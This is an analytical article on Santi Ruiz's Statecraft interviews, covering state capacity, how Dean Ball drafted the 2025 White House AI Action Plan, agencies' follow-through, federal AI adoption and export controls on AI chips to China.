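# Santi Ruiz's Statecraft interviews on state capacity and AI policy

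## Santi Ruiz, Statecraft and the idea of state capacity

Santi Ruiz is Senior Editor at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on science and technology policy. He also hosts Statecraft, a newsletter and podcast in which officials explain how they got specific things done in government. Most of the interviews cover subjects unrelated to artificial intelligence, such as AIDS treatment, drone purchases and the New York police. A smaller number deal directly with AI, including interviews on how the White House wrote its 2025 AI strategy and on the difficulties of controlling AI chip exports. State capacity is a recurring theme in both groups.

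Ruiz, born in 1997, came to policy partly through journalism. According to his IFP biography, he covered science and technology for the Washington Free Beacon, tracked civilian casualties from airstrikes for the monitoring group Airwars, and was Executive Director of Interact, a community of technologists. In 2025 he helped edit the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a collection of policy proposals. Some websites call him a co-founder of IFP, but IFP's own site lists him as Senior Editor. The confusion may have begun with a 2023 episode of the podcast The Dynamist, *When Washington Works w/ Santi Ruiz*, which introduced him as co-creator of Statecraft.

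### From exit interviews to a weekly series

Ruiz and Jake Leffew launched Statecraft in 2023 with backing from IFP and the Policy Entrepreneurs Network. In their launch letter, they promised an interview every two weeks. The first guest, on 30 August 2023, was Mark Dybul, who had helped design PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV/AIDS, and later led it.

The idea was Tom Kalil's. Kalil had been a deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and has little formal power over agencies. Introducing Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, Ruiz wrote that Kalil had suggested exit interviews with administration officials, to catch what they knew the moment they were free to speak. (On the newsletter's first anniversary he had thanked another friend, "Parth", for the suggestion.)

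The series has since expanded beyond that plan. By the time of Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview with the former White House adviser Dean Ball, Ruiz was also interviewing political scientists, economists, elected officials and people still in their posts, though he still thought the series' core value came from interviewing people as they left. Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, was interviewed that December while in the job. The audience grew from just over 10,000 subscribers in August 2024 to a few hundred short of 30,000 in January 2026. By then the series had published 109 episodes, and Ruiz had a list of about 400 more people he wanted to interview (Statecraft, 2026).

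Ruiz described how he works in Statecraft's anniversary episode. He began with IFP's contacts, as well as people he knew from right-wing media and veterans of Obama's OSTP, and he asks everyone he speaks to for three more names. An hour of conversation yields about 12,000 words, which he and his editors cut to about 6,000. He focuses on administrative procedure, which outsiders rarely see and insiders often don't know, and avoids daily party politics, which plenty of reporters already cover. His favourite example is Other Transaction Authority, a flexible way for agencies to buy things. Some officials still use slower methods because nobody has told them their agencies have this power.

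### What the term means

Statecraft's About page defines state capacity as "the government's ability to do the things it sets out to do", and adds that people in both parties think this ability has withered. Its examples are the slow response of the Food and Drug Administration to COVID-19, housing shortages, backlogs of several years for entry visas, the launch of the Obamacare website and California's failure to build high-speed rail. (The launch letter had the same list, except that the agency it faulted for a slow response to COVID-19 was the Centers for Disease Control.)

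The definition separates capacity from the size of government and the choice of goals, two things people easily confuse with it. The Obamacare website had a law, a budget and contractors behind it, and it still failed when people tried to use it. It isn't obvious that a bigger or smaller government would have built a better one. People who disagree about whether high-speed rail is a good idea can still agree that California decided to build a line and has not built it. Capacity is therefore not a virtue in itself, since a government could be very good at carrying out a terrible policy.

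Some of the examples fit the definition less neatly. A housing shortage is a failure of capacity only if the government was trying to get houses built, and many local governments have tried to prevent that. A slow visa queue could be a breakdown, or it could suit an administration that wants fewer arrivals. So applying the definition requires knowing the government's goal, and people may disagree about what that goal was when its many agencies have different aims.

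Ruiz declines to offer a general solution to the problem. Liberals and conservatives dispute whether government needs more money or fewer regulations, and according to its About page, Statecraft will interview guests of every ideology without taking a side. It looks instead for lessons that individual officials can use, such as how to persuade their own agency to act, or how to work around the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to seek approval before they put the same questions to ten or more people. Kalil, for example, got a line into the State of the Union address by talking to the speechwriter, but the hard part was building that relationship beforehand.

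There is a decent argument for this approach. Agencies differ so much that a remedy for the immigration service may be useless at the Department of Energy, and officials have to act before the parties agree on the role of the state. But Statecraft is less neutral than its About page suggests. Personal Learnings' *Statecraft*, one reader's annotated catalogue, finds the same argument throughout a whole group of the interviews, that governments fail because well-meant procedural rules accumulate and are almost never removed. Ruiz has argued much the same himself. Thirteen days before the first Statecraft interview, IFP published his defence of the claim that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental reviews, obstructs clean energy. He doesn't think that cutting rules is enough, though. On an American Compass podcast recorded before Donald Trump's second term began,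 he and his host discussed why a more efficient government also needs new investment.

### Two benefit systems

The fullest discussion of the term is in Statecraft's *What Can the Brits Teach Us About State Capacity?* (December 2024). Ruiz's guests were Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the American civic-technology group Code for America, and Andrew Greenway, who helped to set up Britain's Government Digital Service. Pahlka gave what she called the academic definition, a government's ability "to achieve its policy goals", and said that Americans were noticing its absence "even with a robust state and enormous budgets". *The How We Need Now* (Pahlka and Greenway, 2025), the paper they had come to discuss, uses nearly the same words, and Ruiz's own definition differs only in phrasing.

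Greenway's own version is stricter. He spoke of turning "political and democratic intent" into results the public can feel and see. The word "democratic" would exclude an efficient dictatorship, which Ruiz's wording would include. Requiring visible results is odder, because Greenway's best example is a success that hardly anyone noticed.

That example is Universal Credit, which merged several British benefits for people of working age. In the first attempt, officials turned a minister's idea into policy requirements and then technical ones, and outside contractors were to build the result. By Greenway's account, no user had tested it after three years and about half a billion dollars. The government started again with a team of about thirty people from different professions. They built a rough version of the whole service, tried it on a few claimants in one part of the country, corrected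 it and gradually widened the trial. In one meeting, the team showed the minister research in which a detail of the policy made a claimant's benefits drop sharply as income rose, and the minister changed the rule in that meeting. When the pandemic came in 2020, demand rose twelvefold and the system kept working.

Pahlka contrasted this with unemployment insurance in California, where she worked on a backlog of 1.3 million claims. The state had hired about 5,000 contractors to help, but state law allowed only permanent staff to process claims, and an employee needed about 17 years' experience to do it competently. The fraud check made things worse because it flagged any claim whose details did not match official databases, including those of honest people who had left out a middle initial. Claims that criminals filed by computer with stolen data matched perfectly and were paid.

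California had spent money and hired people, and nobody disputed the aim, so it is a clearer case than most on the About page. Ruiz pressed Pahlka on the weak point of the remedy, asking how officials could avoid responding to fraud with yet more process when voters care a great deal about it and, in a democracy, that pressure will always be there. Pahlka replied that legislators should remove rules as readily as they add them, and should use oversight to find out which of their own mandates had tied an agency's hands. She did not say what would lead legislators to do this. Greenway was franker about the difficulty. He said Universal Credit recovered only after everyone had admitted there was a crisis, and that such work is still rare in Britain and usually happens under exceptional leaders.

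### Whether AI makes the debate obsolete

If so much of the trouble is paperwork, software that reads and writes might be able to do it. Ruiz put a version of this idea to Pahlka and Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation who works on AI policy, before an audience in San Francisco in September 2024. The recording appeared the next month as Statecraft's *How to Build State Capacity* (2024), and about three of its 35 minutes are on the question "Will AI make the whole state capacity debate obsolete?" Both guests have argued the matter at more length elsewhere, and neither offers much support for a yes.

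Pahlka's reasons concern people and politics. She told a Senate committee that AI could lighten the burdens on civil servants, "but not without the workforce we need" (Pahlka, 2024), meaning staff who understand the old systems and the purpose of the policy as well as the new technology. She complained to Ruiz that agencies digitise every step of a process when they should drop many of the steps. Using AI to fill in a pointless form faster would not remove the form. In ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era* she added a political obstacle, which is that almost every rule that works badly benefits some group. AI might help officials find their way through New Jersey's 7,119 pages of unemployment insurance regulations, but repealing any of them would still take political will.

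In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, could upset the balance between state and society. They start from the view of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" where state and society keep each other in check. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government that used it for surveillance and control could become despotic, while one that fell behind private groups using the same technology could lose its legitimacy. In a later interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Hammond discussed how governments might lose legitimacy as AI makes private substitutes for public services cheap to arrange and floods courts and regulators with automated filings.

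On Hammond's account, AI increases both the government's workload and its powers, and the outcome depends on which grows faster. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap*, another Forethought paper, that a government that adopts AI much more slowly than companies do will be unable to respond to the dangers AI creates, but that hasty adoption has its own dangers, such as unsafe systems and dependence on their suppliers. This reverses Ruiz's question, because an agency needs technical staff, workable procurement and usable data before it can use AI well, and people who complain about state capacity say the government lacks these things.

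Pahlka's argument has one gap, since she assumes in her examples that AI is a tool for staff to use. Systems that could redesign a process themselves might need fewer of the skilled people she wants to hire, so that part of her view could soon be outdated. Her point about political will would still hold, because a legislature would have to agree to the redesign.

### How far to trust the interviews

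Statecraft's evidence is mostly testimony from people with a stake in how the story is told. The About page asks readers to suggest guests who can "reasonably claim ownership" of a policy, which favours those whose policies went well. Ruiz does ask about failures, and some guests insist that the credit belongs to a team. Even so, a collection of successes is weak evidence about causes. If a dozen effective officials all cultivated the president's speechwriter, we would still need to know how many ineffective officials did the same to judge whether it helped.

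Ruiz has also largely let guests see the edited transcript before publication, and a few demand the final say. He said in the anniversary episode that some of those few give a lively interview and then "hack away at the good stuff", and that what he could publish sometimes differed greatly from the recording. He finds elected officials and people hoping to return to government the most guarded. That is a good reason to prefer exit interviews and to read interviews with sitting officials with care.

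Ruiz also has close ties to several of his guests. He has told listeners that Dean Ball was a teammate at trivia nights, and that the Yale law professor Zachary Liscow was a colleague at IFP. Before interviewing Liscow, he said he feared a conversation that was "just all of us nodding in agreement". The economists Ben Jones and Chris Snyder held IFP fellowships when they appeared, and three former leaders of the office that awarded federal semiconductor subsidies were guests while writing about that office for an IFP project. Pahlka has been a guest more often than anyone else, and Ruiz told Statecraft's readers that he was part of her Recoding America Fund, which plans to spend $120 million over six years on state capacity. He is open about these ties, so readers can allow for them. But IFP advocates policies in the same fields, including AI, and a host who shares his guest's diagnosis is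 less likely to ask what would prove it wrong.

Ruiz himself named a further weakness in January 2026, when he wrote that single interviews can reveal new facts but are "not the ideal mode for digging up a full story", which takes several voices and more time. He planned some longer, more investigative episodes. From then until mid-March, nearly all the issues he published were interviews with one guest, though he also published an essay on government data. The closest to his plan was a long episode on Trump's economic policy with three guests, whom he described as thoughtful liberals and one of whom was a colleague from IFP. In the spring he published an essay on Richard Nixon's attempts to control the bureaucracy and more interviews, including one with a reporter on the Department of Homeland Security.

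## From a White House AI plan to action by agencies

Statecraft's fullest account of how AI policy gets written comes from Dean Ball, who worked at OSTP in the spring and summer of 2025. Ruiz interviewed him in September, a few weeks after he left, and introduced him as the "organizing author" of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. The plan came out on 23 July 2025 and made more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies. In *America's AI Action Plan*, a launch-day post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball named its official authors as OSTP director Michael Kratsios, the president's AI adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, who was serving as both Secretary of State and national security adviser. But Ball handled most of the drafting and the dealings with agencies, and he explained in the interview how he did it.

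### An office that can only ask

OSTP runs no programmes and controls no other agency's budget. Ball put its staff at 25 or 30 when he left, and had heard that it was about 150 under Joe Biden. He said it has usually been the "little brother" of the National Security Council (NSC), the larger White House staff for foreign and defence policy. When Ruiz repeated this to Kratsios in October 2025, Kratsios suggested there was "a slight misunderstanding", because no part of the president's executive office has the budget to do much. He said its offices exist to advise the president and bring agencies together. Ruiz added a note to the Statecraft transcript saying he wasn't sure what the misunderstanding was. Kratsios and Ball agree that OSTP has to persuade agencies such as the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to act, because the laboratories, research grants and technical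 standards belong to them.

Its main advantage in this case was control of the draft. When a White House proposal affects several departments, each of them comments on it in what is called the interagency process. The White House then seeks each department's clearance, or formal agreement to the text. Some comments improve the document and others contradict what another department wants, and the person who "holds the pen" decides which go in. Ball held the pen for most of the time the plan was in development.

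The rest of his influence was informal. He had consulted former OSTP staff from every administration back to Bill Clinton's second term, and learned that job titles below the top rank mattered little. People invited him to meetings if they thought he would say something useful, and few of them knew much about AI. A former Statecraft guest, whom he wouldn't name, advised him to visit the agencies in person. He was also lucky that when Rubio reorganised the NSC in late May, anything vaguely related to AI passed to OSTP and so to Ball. He thought this made OSTP stronger within the White House and perhaps a little weaker outside it, since a Cabinet secretary can more easily resist a proposal that no longer has the NSC's backing.

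### From executive order to launch

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and on 23 January 2025 he ordered that a plan to replace it be ready within 180 days. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), recorded a week after the plan's launch, Kratsios said the team had debated during the transition whether to write another AI strategy. He said they settled on an "action" plan because they wanted people to start doing things as soon as possible.

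OSTP then asked the public for ideas and received a little over 10,000 comments, from AI companies, banks, Hollywood stars and dairy farmers, among others. Ball found a small share of them extremely useful, particularly some specific proposals on electricity for data centres. He wanted to include a section on agriculture, but there weren't enough proposals he felt sure of. Most of the research behind the plan dated from before he joined the government. He concluded that the White House is a poor place to develop new ideas, because there is little time and officials can't publish half-formed thoughts for others to criticise. If he is right, people who arrive with finished proposals have the most influence on such a plan, which gives think tanks like IFP an advantage.

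By late April the draft was about 75 per cent the same as the final version. Ball feared that sending it to every department for comment would lead to leaks, delay, and objections from career officials whose standing he had no way to judge. So he sent each agency only the objectives that named it or that he thought affected it. Each objective has a paragraph of explanation followed by a few recommended actions, and if one action out of five named an agency, that agency got all five. The Department of Commerce received nearly the whole plan this way. Dividing the plan created some 20 to 40 small interagency processes, which ran at the same time. Offices inside the White House reviewed the full text about a month before publication. Agencies saw all of it only at the very end, and cleared only their own parts.

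This was quick, but it gave up part of what the interagency process is for. Ball explained that a young White House official may not know that the State Department already works on his subject until State comments. Under Ball's method, an agency he had overlooked would see the relevant passage too late to change much. Elsewhere he complained about officials who gave him two hours to clear a memo and withheld the context. The agencies he consulted had weeks to discuss the passages that concerned them, but they also had to do so without seeing the whole plan.

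Ball also used AI to simulate the objections that different agencies would probably raise. He wanted to have already thought about the problem when a veteran of the National Science Foundation told him that something wasn't feasible. He did not say how often the simulated objections matched the real ones, so his account doesn't show how well AI can predict them.

He could design his own procedure because the plan binds nobody. An executive order tells agencies what they "shall" do. The plan is a report, and Ball called it a "should" document with no "shalls", limited to things agencies could do with their existing legal powers and money. Its recommendations mostly read like orders, with verbs such as "revise" and "convene", but they come under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, likewise stresses that the plan's contents are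 only proposals. Trump signed three executive orders at the launch, on data centre permits, ideological bias in AI and AI exports, and Ball's office ran the usual interagency process for those.

Agencies can ignore a plan that only says what they "should" do, so Ball spent the last two and a half months before publication on persuasion. Some of this was about wording, but much of it was visiting agency heads to explain why he wanted something, and he says none of them was surprised by the result. Speeches at the launch by five Cabinet secretaries, the vice president and the president added to the pressure. Ball had expected the press to call the plan reckless, but the reception was better than that. In his last two or three weeks, he noticed many more officials asking for OSTP's opinion and saying they were keen to carry out the plan.

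### Tracking foreign AI laboratories

Ruiz tested this account on one recommendation. He described it as having the intelligence agencies monitor China's leading AI laboratories and pass what they learn to policymakers. The published wording is vaguer and doesn't mention China. It reads "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security, according to *Noteworthy* (2025), which reproduces the text with comments from researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank. The recommendation gives the job to the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, the NSC, OSTP and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Many of the plan's recommendations start by naming a lead agency, but this one doesn't say which of the five participants is in charge.

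The passage on foreign intelligence also appears under a heading about AI adoption, next to a proposal for regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to host trials of new AI tools. By Ball's rule, the FDA should have received that passage too. The agencies that matter here are the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS commented that the intelligence agencies typically focus on other countries and the Commerce Department on the United States, and that they rarely combine their analyses.

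Ruiz doubted that OSTP could make this happen. He said intelligence agencies are notoriously hard to coordinate, and that the size of an office's staff must have some bearing on what it can do, even if it isn't decisive. Ball agreed that this was one of the hardest items in the plan, and said it was part of the reason he had left. He understood the technology, but that didn't help him get an intelligence agency to do something, and he had barely worked with them. He said OSTP needed implementers who knew their way around the agencies and had the trust of officials there. They should first try to settle a problem with the agency directly, and if that failed, someone should call the White House chief of staff, because the work would get done if the White House cared about it.

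Ruiz said that a Cabinet secretary has no time to read fortnightly reports on whether an agency is keeping its commitments, so someone needs a staff to do it. Ball accepted that OSTP would have to grow. He added that officials need a forcing function, a deadline or public event that makes them finish. In his experience, agencies carry out the parts of executive orders that have dates attached, and an event where the president will speak works even better. The Defense Secretary could announce the date of his visit to a military drone test site, which the plan also proposes. It is harder to see what would force officials to finish setting up secret reporting on foreign laboratories, since it has no public opening.

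Only CAISI's part of this work is public. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment, made jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, of what Kimi K3 can do in cyberattacks. Anyone can obtain these models. There is no public evidence of whether intelligence agencies now tell policymakers more about what the laboratories have yet to release, or of how agencies use CAISI's results.

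### Decisions that wait for one person

Ball's confidence in support from the top fits this administration's preference for governing through Cabinet secretaries with clear lines of command and fewer White House "czars" responsible for single issues. Ruiz pointed out that if every decision has to go up the hierarchy, decisions pile up at the top, as they did under Richard Nixon.

His example was Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, who insisted on personally reviewing every contract worth more than $100,000. According to Scientific American's *NOAA Has 'Ground to a Halt' amid Backlog of Unsigned Contracts*, more than 200 contracts at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the government's weather and ocean agency, were waiting for him in the spring of 2025. He reviewed about two dozen a week, so the backlog alone would have taken about two months. Another 5,700 NOAA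 contracts were due to expire that year, though some were presumably too small to need his signature. Each contract also had to get past two lower-ranking appointees before it reached him. A Commerce spokeswoman defended the department's approach as part of modernising NOAA.

None of those contracts was for the AI plan. But the same secretary oversees CAISI and the government's standards institute, and the plan mentions his department so often that Ball sent it almost everything.

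Ball called this a known failure of the management style that companies also have. Ball said that Trump is not a micromanager but some of his secretaries are. Their deputies then become chokepoints too, he said, so nobody goes to the secretary without them. He joked that AI copies of secretaries might one day allow as much micromanagement as anyone wanted.

Kristi Noem also imposed the same $100,000 rule when she was Secretary of Homeland Security. Axios' *The last holdouts at Noem's DHS* (2026) reports that it delayed the department's work and held up disaster recovery money. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, scrapped the rule in the spring of 2026 to clear the backlog, according to GovCIO's *DHS Secretary Touts New Contract Review Policy*. Ruiz returned to Noem's department in a November 2026 interview, which Statecraft advertised partly by mentioning the border wall contracts stuck on her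 desk. Few projects have mattered more to Trump than the wall. If even those contracts could get stuck, White House support isn't enough, and Ball's remedy depends on somebody there noticing the delay and having time to chase it.

### Data centres on federal land

The sharpest policy disagreement in the interview is over building data centres on federal land, the subject of a long executive order Biden had signed. Ball wanted to "turn down the volume" on the idea. He argued that land isn't what holds up construction and that people resent what looks like a public sacrifice for the benefit of distant billionaires. He expected opposition to AI to come more through local campaigns against data centres than through new regulation. Tim Fist, IFP's director of emerging technology policy, had wanted companies to accept conditions such as better cybersecurity in exchange for the land. Ball saw the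 appeal but distrusted the government as a landlord, because a later administration could write whatever it liked into the lease.

Ruiz, who worked for IFP at the time, added a note beneath Ball's answer in the transcript, disagreeing with it. IFP accepts that there is plenty of private land, but sees an advantage in federal sites because one authority can handle siting, permits and other approvals, and can use national security powers to speed them up. A second note reported that on 8 September the Department of Energy had invited proposals for data centres at the Idaho National Laboratory and had required bidders to include a security plan, which is close to what Fist wanted.

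Kratsios unintentionally helped IFP's case the next month. He told Ruiz that many of the delays in building data centres occur at state and local level, where the federal government can do little beyond asking. He also listed federal land among the things it controls, and said the Department of Energy had already announced four sites. Since then the department's nuclear security agency has chosen the company Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River in South Carolina. So the administration has done more with federal land than Ball hoped. But by August 2026 the Wilson Center could find no completed data centre and no measured reduction in permitting time from any of this work, so nobody can yet say whether IFP is right about speed. Ball's worry about leases will take longer to test, because it concerns what future governments do.

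### What Ball and Kratsios said about AI safety

In November 2024, Ball argued that a Trump administration might be more receptive to concerns about AI safety than one led by Kamala Harris. When Ruiz asked about this a year later, Ball said he felt "great about that thesis". He reasoned that the Democrats are a coalition of interest groups, so a person worried about AI and biological weapons has to explain why the teachers' unions should care. Republicans, in his view, respond to large, simple aims, and he thought keeping AI under human control could be one of them. He saw a danger that they would treat AI as a repeat of their fights over social media.

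Kratsios spoke under tighter limits. Ruiz told readers that there were constraints on the topics Kratsios could discuss, without listing them, and that the White House had not yet cleared the video for release. Ruiz interviewed him by video link on 18 October 2025, during a government shutdown, before a conference audience at Lighthaven in Berkeley. Lighthaven's hosts tend to be more worried than most about where AI is heading, and Ruiz's last question was what Kratsios would say to them. Kratsios answered that no administration had done more to bring Americans the benefits of technology. He said that other countries with different values were also developing AI and the United States could not control them, so it should get the world to use American systems. The danger he described was falling behind, and the interview ended without him giving a view on whether people might lose control of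 the technology.

This was consistent with his remarks at CSIS in July, where he said that fear of hypothetical risks had driven nearly all of Biden's AI policy. It also fits an earlier Statecraft interview from autumn 2024, before he returned to government. Ruiz recalled that they had discussed how the first Trump administration balanced "protect" measures, such as getting the Chinese company Huawei's equipment out of allies' networks, against "promote" measures that help American firms sell abroad. Neither category includes safety in the Lighthaven sense.

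Events have given Ball's thesis some support. In June 2026, after partners of the AI company Anthropic reported ways to get around the safeguards on its newest model, the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to it. Slower, preventive work has produced fewer visible results. The plan called for stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen, and for OSTP to arrange a way for suppliers to warn each other about suspicious customers. After a year, the Wilson Center found no public sign of either, though it says some work may be secret. OSTP itself was responsible for arranging the warning system, so another agency's reluctance doesn't explain the lack of visible progress there.

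### What agencies had done by August 2026

Ruiz has not returned to the plan in any detail. None of Statecraft's episodes from September to mid-November, or from December 2025 to June 2026, is devoted to AI in government. In a March 2026 interview about writing the National Security Strategy, Ball's interview comes up only as an earlier one of a similar kind. Information about the plan's outcome has to come from other sources.

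The Wilson Center counts 103 recommendations in the plan and checked each against the public record as of 27 August 2026. It found that agencies had completed a public output for seven, partly carried out 54 and were working on nine. It could not verify the other 33. GovCIO's *One Year Later* describes several recommendations that have become working programmes. Agencies can now buy commercial AI systems through shared agreements, for example, and a programme that gives researchers access to computing power has supported more than 600 teams. But there was still no public market for trading computing power of the kind the plan proposed, and the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its AI export programme but had not named any package it would back.

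So 61 of the 103 had at least some result, which is respectable for a document that no agency had to obey. But the figure overstates the plan's progress, because "completed" means that an agency issued something, and most of the evidence consists of documents such as guidance, requests for information and funding notices. An agency can publish a framework without the money, builders and outside consent that a power line needs. Data centre security is a typical case. Ruiz had pressed Ball on who would see that work through, and a year later the standards institute had produced an initial draft with a threat analysis and basic recommendations.

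It is also hard to tell how much of this was due to Ball's persuasion. The Department of Energy had identified 16 possible data centre sites in April 2025, three months before the plan came out, and the computing programme for researchers was already running as a pilot. The most visible progress in infrastructure is on permits and federal sites, and in foreign policy the export programme has moved furthest. Both were backed by executive orders signed on the day of the launch, so they are poor evidence of what the plan's "should" recommendations can achieve on their own.

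### AI inside the agencies

The plan also urged the government to use more AI itself, and agencies report that it does. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, up 69 per cent in a year and five times the number in 2023. Large agencies accounted for 76 per cent of these uses, while the 11 small agencies that reported had 60 in total. Where agencies gave the stage of a project, nearly 60 per cent were pilots or had not yet been deployed.

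These figures come from the agencies' own inventories and are rough. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical software as AI. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report, and the count leaves out any AI use by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. Part of the growth probably reflects clearer instructions on what to report.

More worryingly, some required information was missing for more than 85 per cent of the "high-impact" systems already in operation. These systems serve as a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people, such as whether someone gets a benefit. The White House budget office requires agencies to report how they test and monitor them and how people can appeal. Missing information doesn't prove that nobody did the test, but it prevents outsiders from checking.

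*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, examines the rules behind those reports. The budget office's 2025 AI memo keeps much of Biden's framework but gives agencies more freedom. They can exempt small pilots from the full requirements and waive a safeguard that would unacceptably obstruct their work. Each agency designs its own procedure for doing this. The Department of Homeland Security tracks waivers in a central system and reviews them every year. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small criminal justice agency, expected to need no waivers and was still writing its procedure for granting them.

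Langevin traces the difference to staff. The Biden administration had hired at least 200 AI specialists, but many were still on probation when the 2025 cuts began, which made them easy to dismiss. Whole digital teams disappeared, and she finds it hard to tell how much expertise is left. Stricter wording might not have helped much. She cites a 2023 study that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of the actions that earlier federal laws and orders on AI said agencies "shall" take.

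## Writing and enforcing export controls on AI chips

Export controls are legally binding, unlike the AI Action Plan's recommendations. They bar companies from sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules for products with both civilian and military uses, decides on licence applications and investigates violations. It can also put a foreign firm on its Entity List, which cuts the firm off from most American technology unless BIS grants a licence. Few people had heard of BIS before October 2022, when it restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* notes that BIS has since become one of the main regulators of the chip designer Nvidia. The American government restricts these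 chips because training the strongest AI models takes very large numbers of them, China cannot yet make enough good ones, and officials fear their military use.

Guests on Statecraft have raised three problems with export controls on AI chips. Officials must decide which chips China may have, apply that decision in a way companies can predict, and find out when somebody breaks the rules.

### Selling China some chips

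In his September 2025 interview with Dean Ball, Ruiz asked about the B30A, a new Nvidia chip with half the performance of the company's best at half the price. Ball said there was a legitimate case for selling China more chips, and summarised the version from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On this view, if Chinese companies can't buy American chips, they will build their own industry, which could later flood the world market. The United States should therefore sell them some very good chips to keep them dependent, while tightening controls on chipmaking equipment. The strategy requires both measures, because the dependence lasts only until Chinese factories can make comparable chips.

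Ball called this "a very reasonable strategy" but said that someone still had to implement it. He wanted the government to set how much better an exported chip could be than China's best, and how many could be exported. The number matters because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can't make enough AI chips for everyone. Nvidia sells all it can get, so sending a chip to China leaves one fewer for other customers. With a fixed quota, everyone would know roughly what share of TSMC's output China was getting.

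Ruiz then asked whether American companies should have the right of first refusal, so that China could buy only chips they had turned down. Ball liked the idea ("What could be more America First?") but thought companies could easily "lawyer" their way around it. If American demand exceeds supply, as both men assumed, a strict right of first refusal would leave China with almost no chips.

In a note to the transcript, Ruiz disclosed that IFP thinks selling China the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, "carries significant risk". The note also says, incorrectly, that the United States banned H20 exports in 2023. The government tightened its chip rules that October, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with them. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) reports that the Trump administration banned the chip in April 2025, reversed itself in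 July and began issuing licences in August, after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue.

So Nvidia could sell the H20 legally for well over a year. More than a million went to China in 2024, according to TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025), which summarises an interview with IFP's Tim Fist. He said the ban was overdue because the H20 was exceptionally good at running already-trained AI models. He wanted a dedicated government team to spot such gaps six months ahead, before companies could stockpile.

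### The H200 decision

In January 2026 the administration adopted a version of the strategy Ball had described. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible, under certain conditions, for China to buy chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. A company's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. Making chips for China must not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. Buyers must also screen their own customers so that banned parties can't use the chips remotely.

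This partly meets Ball's condition. It limits sales to China, but the limit rises with American sales, and at the maximum China would get one in every three chips sold in the two countries. It also offers a weaker version of Ruiz's first refusal, since it protects American orders only after allowing for "normal lead times" and doesn't require anyone to offer the chips to American buyers first. To check the condition on factory capacity, BIS would have to know what a factory would otherwise have made, which lawyers could easily dispute.

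Ruiz discussed the decision the day after it came out, in Statecraft's *One Year of Trump's Economic Statecraft*. Peter Harrell, who had worked on international economics in Biden's White House, saw the decision as part of a broader détente. He had expected Trump to be tough on China, but in the second half of 2025 Trump had moved towards what Harrell called a managed trading relationship.

Daleep Singh, a deputy national security adviser under Biden, called the new approach a "seismic error". He said Biden had tried to put a high fence around a few vital technologies, and Trump had replaced it with "a tolled drawbridge". Singh also rejected the premise of Huang's argument, saying that "lock-in is a myth" because a 2022 Chinese directive, Document 79, had ordered state-owned companies to remove American chips by 2027. In his view, China wanted the H200 only until Huawei had a comparable chip,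 perhaps in late 2027.

Beijing soon blocked H200 imports, according to the episode listing for *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*. This gives Singh some support, because a government that turns the chips away is not going to let itself become dependent on them. But the block is hard to reconcile with his other claim, that China needed the chips to bridge a gap. The block may not have lasted. In July, Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies warned, in an article in its *Bureau of Industry and Security* collection, that even limited sales of high-end chips to Chinese buyers were a serious risk.

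Singh complained that the United States had received little in return beyond some soybean purchases, renewed supplies of rare earths and a presidential trip to Beijing. Ruiz objected that the rare earths, which American manufacturers need, were "a pretty big deal". Singh agreed, but said that the result of such trades depends on which side can stand more pain, and that China's government thinks its side can.

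The third guest, Arnab Datta, was Ruiz's colleague at IFP. IFP's own reports, which came up in the discussion, warn that selling Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, could eliminate the American lead in computing power. Another view in the discussion was that the planned sales were too small to do this, and were probably a win compared with mass sales of the newer Blackwell chips, which the administration had considered. Both views could be right because, as Ball had said, the effect depends on how many chips are sold.

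### Rules that companies can't predict

Ball thought a global licensing rule would give chipmakers, data centre operators and foreign governments the predictability they lacked. He thought it would also keep most AI computing in the United States and favour American companies in the computing that others built abroad. Biden's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 was a similar attempt, but Ball said it was complicated and divided countries into strange groups that offended people. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

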